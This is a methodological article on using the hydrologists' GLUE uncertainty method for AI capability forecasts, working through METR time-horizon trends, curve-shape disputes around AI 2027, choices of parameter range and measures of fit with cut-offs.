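# Uncertainty bands for AI capability forecasts by the GLUE method: how many fitted curves match the past, and which should be kept

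## What the method does and which AI trends it would be applied to

Generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) is a method for drawing an uncertainty band around a model's forecast. It is unrelated to the language-understanding benchmark of the same acronym. Hydrologists developed it because they kept finding that quite different versions of a river model reproduced the same measured flow about equally well. A modeller using GLUE keeps every version that fits acceptably, not just the best one, and forecasts with all of them, weighting each by its fit.

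Forecasters of AI progress face the same difficulty. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled human needs. A statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fits several growth curves to METR's measurements. A straight line on a log scale, meaning steady exponential growth, gives a mean date of July 2032 for a system that completes 125-year tasks half the time. A quadratic, which lets the growth speed up, gives December 2029. Both curves fit the measurements about equally well.

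The reanalysis also gives an error range for each curve, but these ranges do not account for doubt about whether the curve has the right shape. For the straight line, the 95% interval covers uncertainty about the slope and runs from June 2031 to October 2033. A forecaster who had tried only that line would have reported an interval that begins eighteen months after the quadratic's mean date.

### From sorting model runs to forecasting with them

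GLUE grew out of a technique that George Hornberger, Robert Spear and Peter Young developed around 1980. They ran an environmental model many times with randomly drawn parameter values and classed each run as behavioural if it reproduced what the real system did well enough, and non-behavioural otherwise. They then compared the parameter values in the two groups. A parameter mattered to the result if its values differed sharply between the groups, and probably did not if they looked the same.

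The hydrologist Keith Beven began his own random-parameter runs (Monte Carlo runs) at about the same time. GLUE added the step of using the behavioural pile for prediction. Beven and Binley (1992), in *The future of distributed models*, set out the procedure for models that divide a catchment, the land draining to a river, into many small pieces. They allowed that different sets of values might be equally likely as simulators of the same catchment. The procedure needed a parallel computer in 1992, but a laptop can run it in seconds for a trend curve with two or three adjustable numbers.

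Beven was motivated partly by distrust of his own field's forecasts. Beven (1993), in *Prophecy, reality and uncertainty in distributed hydrological modelling*, wrote that distributed hydrological models were so hard to calibrate and validate that applying them was "more an exercise in prophecy than prediction". The method became popular and has attracted criticism ever since. A review twenty years on by Beven and Binley (2014), *GLUE*, covers the continuing controversy, including disagreement over what the method's uncertainty bounds mean.

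### The procedure

For a trend in AI, the steps would run as follows.

1. Choose the candidate curves, such as a straight line in log terms or an S-curve, and a plausible range for each adjustable number in them. One complete choice of values is a parameter set. For the straight line it is just a starting level and a slope.
2. Draw a large number of parameter sets at random from those ranges and compute the curve that each one produces.
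3. Score every curve against the record. GLUE calls the score a likelihood measure, but it can be any explicit measure of fit and need not be a probability.
4. Fix a cut-off and reject every parameter set that scores below it. The remaining sets are the behavioural ones.
5. Extend the behavioural curves into the future and form weighted quantiles. If parameter set i has score Lᵢ, its weight is wᵢ = Lᵢ / ΣLⱼ, where the sum runs over all the behavioural sets. At each future date, line up the predictions from lowest to highest and add up their weights along the way. The prediction at which the running total reaches 5% is the bottom of a 90% band, and the one at which it reaches 95% is the top.

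Nearly all the contentious choices are in steps 1 and 4, where someone has to decide which curves to try and how poor a fit to reject. Freer and Beven (2001), in *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling*, consider it an advantage that the modeller has to make these choices openly, so others can challenge them. They also point out that different models may contribute to the band at different times, and that the distribution of predictions may change shape. In the METR example, the line and the quadratic would give nearly the same prediction for next month, but for 2030 they might give two separate clusters of predictions with few in between.

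The usual alternative to GLUE assumes that each observation equals the model's prediction plus an error. The analyst finds the parameter set that makes the errors smallest, then works out how far the parameters could move from there before the fit got noticeably worse. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, describes all possible models as a space in which the best fit is a single point and the error bar is a small patch around it. When hydrologists searched the whole space by brute force, they commonly found acceptable fits far outside the patch. The "best" point could also jump somewhere else when they changed the calibration data or the measure of performance.

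Beven argues that the standard approach uses tools designed for problems where the form of the model is correct and the deviations behave like measurement error, whereas a river model has errors in both its structure and its inputs. GLUE does not require that any one model be correct. Statisticians have objected to this from early on because, without a formal account of the errors, the resulting weights are not true probabilities. Beven replies that a modeller can use a formal likelihood in step 3 whenever its assumptions look believable. Bayesian methods can also forecast with several curves at once by combining many model structures, though Beven complains that they still treat each structure as if it were correct.

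### Equifinality

Equifinality means that many different curves or parameter sets reproduce the same record acceptably. Before Beven applied the word to models in 1993, Ludwig von Bertalanffy had used it in his general systems theory, and students of landforms had long used it to say that similar hills or valleys could result from quite different histories. Some behavioural models will always score better than others on a given record, but Beven claims that the lower-scoring ones "cannot easily be rejected" once the modeller admits how much error there is in the data and in the modelling. Calling a curve "behavioural" therefore means that it fits a particular record acceptably at a particular level of error, not that it is true. A longer or cleaner record could lead the modeller to reject it.

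In hydrology, many different fits usually match the data because the model has more parameters (adjustable numbers) than the measurements can determine. AI trend curves are much simpler, and most have only two to five parameters. Their forecasts are uncertain because the record is short and the forecasts extend far beyond it. A slight bend in the curve that barely changes the fit to three years of data can shift the forecast date for a distant threshold by years.

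No published AI forecast appears to use GLUE by name. Hydrologists have shown how the method behaves on rivers, and AI analysts have fitted competing curves by other means. Any claim about how GLUE would behave on AI trends is therefore an inference from that work, and its strength depends on what the AI records look like.

### Inputs and scaling laws

Some of these records track the inputs to AI development. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Training data is usually counted in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Both have grown by orders of magnitude, so forecasters work with logarithms, which turn steady exponential growth into a straight line over time. Forecasters who expect money, chips or text to run short would also want to include an S-curve among the candidate curves.

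A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's loss or score to its size, training data or compute. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of adjustable weights in the AI model, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that no increase in N or D can get below. A parameter set for GLUE would be one choice of the five numbers E, A, B, α and β. These are separate from the AI model's billions of weights, which engineers also call parameters. Equifinality could arise here because, over a limited range of sizes, a curve that falls quickly towards a high floor can look much like one that falls slowly towards a low floor.

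The formula contains no dates. To predict a date, a forecaster has to combine the formula with a forecast of inputs, then connect the predicted loss to something the system can do.

### Capability over time

METR's measure comes with an interpretable unit. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve for system j as

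log(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ − βⱼ log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success and t the human time. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(αⱼ/βⱼ). For GPT-4 it comes to about 4 minutes. Release dates play no part in this fit. They enter only afterwards, when METR plots the horizons against time and draws a trend through them. Each point on the famous chart is therefore the output of one curve fit and the input to another.

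A time horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long a system can work unattended. Success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on roughly a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ greatly.

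Measurements are least reliable at the top of the scale, and METR warns that those above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added this warning in May 2026, along with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In November its staff published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that measurement is becoming more difficult. The unreliable measurements complicate any comparison of a line with a quadratic, because the newest points strongly influence the curvature.

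The Epoch Capabilities Index trades the interpretable unit for breadth. The research group Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*, using an approach that Ho and colleagues developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Single benchmarks have short useful lives: weak systems all score near zero, and strong ones all score near the maximum. The index joins them into one long scale by comparing systems that took several of the same tests. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

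1 / (1 + e^(−αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ)))

where Cₘ is the model's capability, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty and αᵦ is a slope. Epoch estimates all of these together. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but a rise in the index from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on the first and from 25% to 72% on the second.

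Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When it launched the index, Epoch found that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship held, linear growth in the index would correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon.

### How these records differ from a river's

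A river gauge can supply hourly readings for decades, whereas Nguyen and Fithian's dataset covers only 26 AI systems. Those 26 points are also not independent. The systems attempted tasks from a common pool, so an error in the human time for one task can shift many of the points together.

Estimates of past AI capability also get revised. When METR adopted a new set of tasks and new testing software, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Hydrologists have a milder form of this problem. Beven notes that a model may predict the average soil moisture over several metres of ground while the instrument averages over a few tens of centimetres, so the same name refers to two different quantities. The difference between capability and scores on these tasks is surely larger.

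Hydrologists can reject many models before checking the fit, because rain that falls on a catchment must run off, evaporate or stay in storage. AI forecasters have no similar conservation law to rule out a bend in the capability curve. A river model also takes rainfall as its input, and next winter's storms may well resemble storms already in the record, whereas a curve of capability against time takes only the date, and every future date is outside the record.

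Estimates of the average pace of growth in AI time horizons so far seem reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human completion times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, even though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This result does not help to choose between a line and a quadratic, because a single doubling time already assumes a line.

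People also change this system on purpose. METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the later pace at about tenfold a year and forecasts that it will slow again once reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of developers' compute spending. If that is right, the bend in the curve came from a budget decision, and another decision could undo it. Unlike a river's flow record, the chart may also influence the system it measures, by affecting such decisions. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among others, and presume that it has also persuaded many people of AI's future investment returns.

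## Choosing the candidate curves and the parameter ranges

A forecaster using GLUE chooses the candidate curves and a range for each of their parameters before scoring any of them. Scoring can remove a curve or reduce its weight, but it cannot add one. If none of the candidates levels off, the final band gives a plateau no chance, however many parameter sets the forecaster draws.

Five curve forms are reasonable candidates for the time-horizon sample. In the formulas below, H is the horizon, t is the time since a starting date, H₀ is the horizon on that date and T is a doubling time.

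| Candidate curve | Formula | Behaviour beyond the record |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | H = H₀ · 2^(t/T) | Doubles at a constant pace |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic in log terms) | H = H₀ · 2^(t/T + ct²), with c > 0 | Doubles ever faster but stays finite |
| S-curve | H = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Looks exponential early on, then levels off at K |
| Two-piece line (in log terms) | Doubling time T₁ up to a break date, T₂ after it | Continues at the newer pace |
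| Finite-time singularity | H = H₀ · (1 − t/s)^(−p) | Becomes infinite at time s |

A good fit to past data is not enough to choose between candidate curves. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's data, which then had only eleven points. The difference in fit was negligible, but one curve was a finite-time singularity that reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other accelerated more gently and reached a horizon of a few months.

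S-curves can also fit the past data well. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid model to METR's data and gets a smaller mean squared error than METR's exponential. Its authors concede that the comparison is not rigorous because their model has more parameters. The sigmoid forecast levels off in the near future, while METR's exponential keeps rising.

### The AI 2027 dispute

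AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. One of its appendices forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches a threshold that each forecaster chose. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

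The forecasters drew most of their parameters at random and ran the simulation many times, much as GLUE does in its first two steps, but they did not then score the draws against the record and reject those that fit poorly. They gave roughly 40% of the probability to an "exponential" curve and about as much to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

titotal, a computational physicist, objected that the forecasters had assumed this second curve without good evidence for it. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, infinitely many doublings fit into a time of T₀/α. With the forecasters' central values of 4.5 months and 10%, that comes to 45 months. The curve is a finite-time singularity, and its end date does not depend on the starting horizon at all.

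A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. This is because the cut adds 36 doublings but delays a ten-year horizon by only about eight months, according to the formula at its central values and without any speed-up from AI doing research.

The forecasters also fixed α at 10% in every run that used this curve, although titotal found it to be one of the most influential numbers in the model. The simulation assumed that better AI would speed up research, which bent the "exponential" option upwards in calendar time. As a result, neither of the two main options was METR's own extrapolation, which is a plain exponential.

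To show how much room the data left, titotal drew six curves, each with a story to justify it.

| Curve | Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the earliest points do not count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster-than-exponential curve | Jurkovic's central values, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
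| "New normal" | The pace of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| "Quadexp" | Progress speeds up slowly, as it has over the whole record | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The long-run pace continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| "Last gasp" | An S-curve levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of the six and does not consider them equally likely. Several would probably fail a cut-off applied to the whole record, since they need a reason to ignore the early points. They are better evidence of how far a forecast depends on its story than of equifinality in the strict sense. The pair of three-parameter fits is a cleaner example, because titotal fitted both to the same data.

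The AI 2027 team replied at length later in 2025. They agreed that one can draw many different curves through the data, and said that titotal's section on this would have fit well on their blog. They rejected most of the other criticisms and thought that, if anything, they should have given more weight to faster-than-exponential growth.

On the nanosecond test, they argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it also implies that if a forecaster randomly samples the starting horizon and the doubling time independently, many of the parameter sets will be combinations that nobody believes.

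They did accept that their code contained errors. The worst one exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, and fixing it moved the median arrival date by nine months. Together, the corrections and improvements prompted by critiques from titotal and Peter Johnson moved the median for the time-horizon version with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. These changes did not settle the argument over the shape of the curve.

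That argument carried over to the group's next model, which forecasts an "automated coder", roughly an AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep. The model's doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. A value of 1 gives exponential growth, and a value below 1 gives faster-than-exponential growth. In January 2026, METR pointed out that changing this factor alone can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on it. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo reports that switching to a pure exponential, with his other settings unchanged, delays the arrival by five years, to 2034.

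One response is to build a model without the troublesome parameter. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and does not use time horizons. Its forecast date depends mostly on how quickly gains in capability turn into automated work and how fast the returns to software research diminish. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, calls the assumptions behind its parameter values "basically educated guesses". The simpler model is easier to argue about, but a forecaster still has to choose ranges for those two rates.

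### Ranges and their units

Suppose a forecaster believes that the doubling time is between 3 and 12 months but has no view on where in that range it falls. The forecaster could draw doubling times uniformly from that range, or draw growth rates uniformly between one and four doublings a year. Both choices seem neutral and cover the same set of curves, but they give different forecasts even before any curves are scored.

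| Quantity drawn uniformly | Share of draws that double faster than every 6 months | Median time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | One third | 6 years 3 months |
| Doublings per year | Two thirds | 4 years |
| Logarithm of either | One half | 5 years |

The difference arises because doubling times of 6 to 12 months make up two thirds of the first range, but the equivalent rates, one to two doublings a year, make up only one third of the second. Taking logarithms removes the conflict, since the logarithm of a rate is the logarithm of the doubling time with its sign reversed and a constant added. The AI 2027 forecasters drew their doubling times from a lognormal distribution, which has the same advantage. Kwa's model is an example of the general problem. He gave triangular distributions to the quantities he had guesses about, and notes that the parameters he calculated from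 them do not have triangular distributions.

Scoring corrects for this only where the data constrain the parameter. METR's data constrain the doubling time of a single exponential fairly tightly, so most badly placed draws will fail the cut-off however the forecaster made them. The data constrain curvature much less, so the range the forecaster chooses for it carries over almost unchanged into the uncertainty band.

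The width of a parameter range also affects how much each form counts. Suppose a forecaster draws 10,000 parameter sets for each of two forms, then doubles one form's range by adding values that fit too badly to be kept, and draws 10,000 again. Only about half as many of that form's sets will be kept, and its share of the band will shrink even though there is no new evidence against it. The forecaster can avoid this by fixing each form's total weight first, then dividing it among that form's behavioural sets.

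An S-curve is harder to handle because its ceiling is nearly impossible to estimate until the data have clearly passed the point where growth starts to slow. AI 2027's second method faced this problem with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. The forecasters wanted to predict when AI would score 1.5, their estimate of the best human's score. They assumed a ceiling of 2.0, tried values from 1.75 to 2.25, and reported that the choice made little difference.

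titotal observed that every ceiling the forecasters tried was above the target. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached the target. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data as well, it came out close to the scores AI had already reached, a result titotal did not believe either. The forecasters defended their ceiling as an informed judgement, but added "within this range" to their claim and later dropped RE-Bench from the model. They had set the dates in their simulation by hand, using the fitted curve only as a guide.

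### Which stretch of the record to use

The choice of data can matter as much as the choice of curve. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the pace of 2019 through 2025 implied that the longest time horizon would grow from about five hours to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month of making a set of forecasts for 2026, the writer thought those for software engineering were "much too conservative".

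Using only the data since 2024 gives a faster doubling time, about four months. In Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, an exponential at that pace puts the arrival of the automated coder in 2030 instead of 2034. Both exponentials are straight lines on a log scale, and the four-year difference comes from the choice of data points.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a revision of this kind. After METR changed its task set and measured several new systems, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the shift in Kokotajlo's median came from his lowering the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

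Recent data are not necessarily a better guide than older data. titotal points out that Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, had many stretches that ran above or below the long-term trend. Leaving out old data can also make a curve seem to fit better than it does. AI 2027 left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off one of its graphs because their horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal replied that the graph left out GPT-3, with a horizon of 2 seconds, but kept GPT-3.5, with a horizon of 8 seconds, and that the curve looked worse with the missing points restored.

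With a two-piece line, a forecaster can sample whether the pace of growth changed in 2024 instead of deciding in advance. If the break date is a parameter, a new pace will start in 2024 in some draws, while in others the break will come at another date or be so slight that the old trend continues. After the break, the line keeps the same pace indefinitely, so the sample also needs a version in which growth later returns to the older rate.

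### What can narrow the choice

If several forms of curve fit the past data, an argument about mechanism might help to choose between them. AI 2027 gives two such arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. The first is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing, the time horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. METR considers this a good argument. The second is that very long tasks depend mostly on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has learned to do month-long projects may not need to learn much more to do year-long ones.

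titotal doubts the second argument, because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. The first is stronger, but it leaves open when the bend begins, and the forecast depends on exactly that. Lifland's own intuition was that it would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He concluded that his curve bent too sharply at short horizons, but kept it because he found nothing equally simple that matched his view better.

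A mechanism can also explain a bend without implying that it will continue. Kokotajlo leaned towards METR's account of the speed-up since 2024, in which growth slows again once companies can no longer scale up reinforcement learning so fast. He noted that other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones nobody expected to grow faster than exponentially. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* takes the opposite view, that faster-than-exponential progress in time horizons is already well under way. Since informed people disagree about what the bend means, a forecaster should keep both forms.

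The best reason to include an S-curve is the history of other technologies. The AI Futures Project concedes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually plateaued, though it thinks AI could be an exception because AI can in principle do everything. This history makes it hard to justify leaving the S-curve out, but it is weak evidence for how high the plateau should be.

A forecaster can reject any curve that falls during the forecast period, because the best available system cannot get worse as long as old systems remain available. For a quadratic, it is better to reject only the curves that peak before the forecast period ends. Requiring c, the coefficient of the squared term, to be positive would also remove curves that slow down but are still rising at the end of the period.

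A similar rule applies to the measurement itself, where an AI's chance of success should not rise as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's horizons with a flexible curve that obeys this rule, and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A bend in the plotted trend may result from measuring difficulty in human time, and not from a change in the pace of progress. Difficulty has risen roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but they see no reason why this should continue for longer tasks.

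A forecaster can check for this by fitting the same candidate curves to the underlying ability scores. Nguyen and Fithian found that these scores, once rescaled, nearly match METR's horizons, so using them is unlikely to change the fits to the present record much. The two scales could still diverge beyond that record.

### Whether the forecaster is choosing the answer

Readers may object that a forecaster with this much discretion can decide on a date and then pick curves that produce it. titotal warned that an unjustifiably complicated model risks "smuggling in the answer you want". GLUE could make this worse, because a band drawn from thousands of simulations looks like a finding even when most of its width comes from a parameter range the forecaster chose.

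In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose parameters. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model before setting some of his. By then the project had added two other methods of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, partly because disagreement over the shape of the time-horizon trend led to such different predictions. One is based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the project found somewhat encouraging. However, the same few people chose the parameters for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

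Defenders of explicit modelling reply that people can dispute a written-down choice separately from the rest of the model, as Freer and Beven argue for GLUE. The AI 2027 dispute supports them. Because the code was public, an outsider could find that α had no range, and Lifland gave it one in his next version. The group now runs a website where readers can enter their own values. The group adds that people who refuse to model AI timelines still act on a guess about them, for instance when deciding whether to start a law degree, and nobody can inspect that guess.

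This reply works well for a parameter that someone has written down, but less well for a curve that nobody thought to include, or for a reader who sees only the finished band. Forecasters can help that reader see the effect of adding or removing a form by publishing a separate band for each form next to the combined one.

### A checklist

Before scoring any curves, a forecaster should:

1. Include at least one form that slows down, one that stays exponential and one that speeds up, and give a reason for each omission.
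2. Give a range to every number that affects the date, including the starting level and the curvature.
3. Draw rates and doubling times on a log scale, or show that the choice of scale makes no difference.
4. Fix the total weight of each form, and link parameters that ought to move together.
5. Choose the stretch of data in advance, then repeat the exercise with a different one.

Some bad choices show up only after scoring. If the accepted values of a parameter fill its whole prior range (the range set before scoring), the record has not constrained it, and the part of the band's width due to that parameter comes from the assumed range. If the accepted values cluster at one end, the range is probably too narrow and has cut off curves that fit. It is also a bad sign if every sampled S-curve has a ceiling above the threshold of interest, or if the forecast date barely moves when the starting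 level changes a billionfold.

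## Choosing a measure of fit and a cut-off

A forecaster who has drawn thousands of curves needs a rule for which ones to keep. Beven reports that runs with random parameters show a whole spectrum of performance, from the best found to the useless. He concludes that no sharp line separates the behavioural models from the rest, and leaves the right criterion as an open question. Beven, Smith and Wood (2011), in *On the colour and spin of epistemic error*, call the choice of threshold "necessarily subjective", although they expect common sense to prevail.

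Hydrologists have mostly used four kinds of rule: a cut-off on an efficiency score, a fixed share of the best runs, a formal likelihood, and limits around each observation. These rules can give very different bands for the same curves and data.

### Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency with a cut-off

The traditional score in hydrology is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is one minus the error variance divided by the variance of the data:

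NSE = 1 − Σ(Mᵢ − Oᵢ)² / Σ(Oᵢ − Ō)²

Here Oᵢ is an observation, Mᵢ is the curve's value at the same date and Ō is the average of all the observations. A perfect fit scores 1. A curve that does only as well as predicting the average every time scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The forecaster picks a cut-off, say 0.9, and rejects every curve that scores below it.

The score has no units, is easy to explain and requires no theory of the errors. Hydrologists use scores like this mainly because the total error in a river model comes from a mixture of sources, and nobody can describe even the form of that mixture beforehand (Smith, Beven and Tawn, 2008, *Informal likelihood measures in model assessment*).

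For a trend, though, the average is a very easy benchmark to beat. A river's flow rises and falls around its average, so a model needs some skill to fit the data better than the average does. AI time horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so almost any rising curve fits them better than their average.

METR's exponential shows how little a high score can mean. For a best-fitting straight line, the efficiency equals the familiar R², and METR reports an R² of 0.98 for its fit in logs, as *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* notes. If a forecaster pivots that line about the centre of the data, so that its slope is wrong by a fraction δ, the efficiency becomes R²(1 − δ²). Because δ is squared, a sizeable error in the slope costs very little. With METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the formula gives these results:

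| Cut-off | Doubling times kept | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.4 to 9.8 months | 4.5 to 8.2 years |
| 0.95 | 6.0 to 8.5 months | 5.0 to 7.1 years |
| 0.97 | 6.4 to 7.8 months | 5.3 to 6.5 years |

Even a cut-off of 0.90 for the fit leaves a range of almost four years for a single family of curves, and nothing in the data supports choosing 0.90 over 0.95.

The efficiency also makes a poor weight. A curve that scores 0.98 gets only 8% more weight than one that scores 0.91, so the uncertainty band depends nearly entirely on which curves the cut-off keeps. As a partial remedy, Beven and colleagues suggest using a measure that falls to zero at the rejection limit. With a cut-off of 0.90, for example, the forecaster could use the efficiency minus 0.90 as the weight. The curve at 0.98 would then get eight times as much weight as the curve at 0.91, and a small change in the cut-off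 would add or remove only curves with little weight.

### Keeping the best runs

A forecaster can keep a fixed share of the runs instead of setting a cut-off score. Beven recounts that Hornberger and colleagues did this in 1985. They found no natural division between good and bad runs, so they classed the top 30% as behavioural for a preliminary sensitivity analysis.

Keeping the best 30% of draws always leaves some curves to forecast with, but which curves remain depends on the ranges the forecaster drew from. If the forecaster doubles a range by adding values that fit the past badly, only about half of the draws fall in the original range, so keeping the best 30% of all the draws means accepting the best 60% of those. The band gets wider because the forecaster considered worse curves. The rule also keeps the same 30% share whether all the curves fit well or all fit badly.

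Setting the cut-off as a distance from the best score makes it depend much less on the ranges. Khatami, Peterson and colleagues (2020) did this for Australian rivers in *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses*. They ran one model with a million parameter sets and another with 1.2 million, and used a guided search to look for the highest score in case the random draws had missed it. They kept every run within a chosen distance of that score, such as 0.03 for a strict cut-off or 0.10 for a relaxed one.

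They call the distance arbitrary and say it is hard to justify objectively. Their experiments also showed that changing only the measure of fit could change how well a model appeared to perform, whether the sample of parameter sets seemed large enough, and which physical processes the accepted runs used to produce the river's flow. An AI forecaster who tries three cut-offs with a single measure of fit has therefore not tested how much the results depend on that measure.

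A distance from the best score still cannot reject every curve, because the best one always passes.

### A formal likelihood

A formal likelihood is the probability of the data given the parameters, under a stated model of the errors. The simplest model assumes that the errors are independent, average zero and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with constant variance. If the analyst estimates that variance from each curve's own misses, the likelihood of a curve is

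L ∝ (σₑ²)^(−n/2)

where σₑ² is the curve's mean squared error and n is the number of observations. Standard theory supplies a cut-off too. For a curve with two adjustable numbers, such as a straight line, the usual 95% region contains every parameter set whose likelihood is at least a twentieth of the best. For a trend with 11 to 15 points and an R² of 0.98, this works out close to an efficiency cut-off of 0.97.

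Beven's complaint concerns the exponent. Take two curves with typical errors of 0.20 and 0.25, in whatever units. The better curve's advantage is (0.25/0.20)ⁿ, which grows quickly with the length of the record:

| Number of observations | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 3 |
| 26 | About 330 |
| 1,000 | About 10⁹⁷ |

A forecaster with five data points would keep both curves, but with a thousand, the slightly worse one gets almost no weight, even though most people looking at the two plots would call both fits good. *Concepts of Information Content and Likelihood in Parameter Calibration* (2014), a paper from the developers of GLUE, describes the likelihood space as "stretched hugely" by the assumption that the errors are purely random.

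According to the same paper, this may be exactly right if the errors are random. A thousand independent observations that each slightly favour one curve add up to overwhelming evidence. The evidence is weaker when the observations share errors. If 1,000 hourly river readings come from 20 storms, and a badly placed rain gauge causes a shared error in all the readings from each storm, the record holds closer to 20 independent pieces of evidence than 1,000. With 20 independent observations, the ratio in the example is about 90. A second storm much like the first also adds less information than a different kind of storm would.

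Stretching is therefore a smaller problem for a trend in AI time horizons than for a river. With 26 systems the ratio is only about 330, and if shared tasks reduce those systems to the equivalent of ten independent ones, it is about 9. The problem returns if the forecaster fits curves to the results on individual tasks. Fifteen systems and 170 tasks make 2,550 combinations, and a likelihood that treats each as independent evidence can produce extreme confidence in the trend, even though the results share the same systems and tasks.

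Critics of GLUE make the opposite charge, that informal measures waste information. The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency depends on a ratio of two averages, so a longer record does not make it favour the better curve more strongly. If the data have a standard deviation of 1, the two curves in the example score 0.96 and 0.94, and their weights differ by about 2% whether there are five observations or a thousand. Mantovan and Todini argued in 2006 that, in a coherent method, every new observation should add information. Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues (2008), in *Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method*, add that an arbitrary measure gives arbitrary results.

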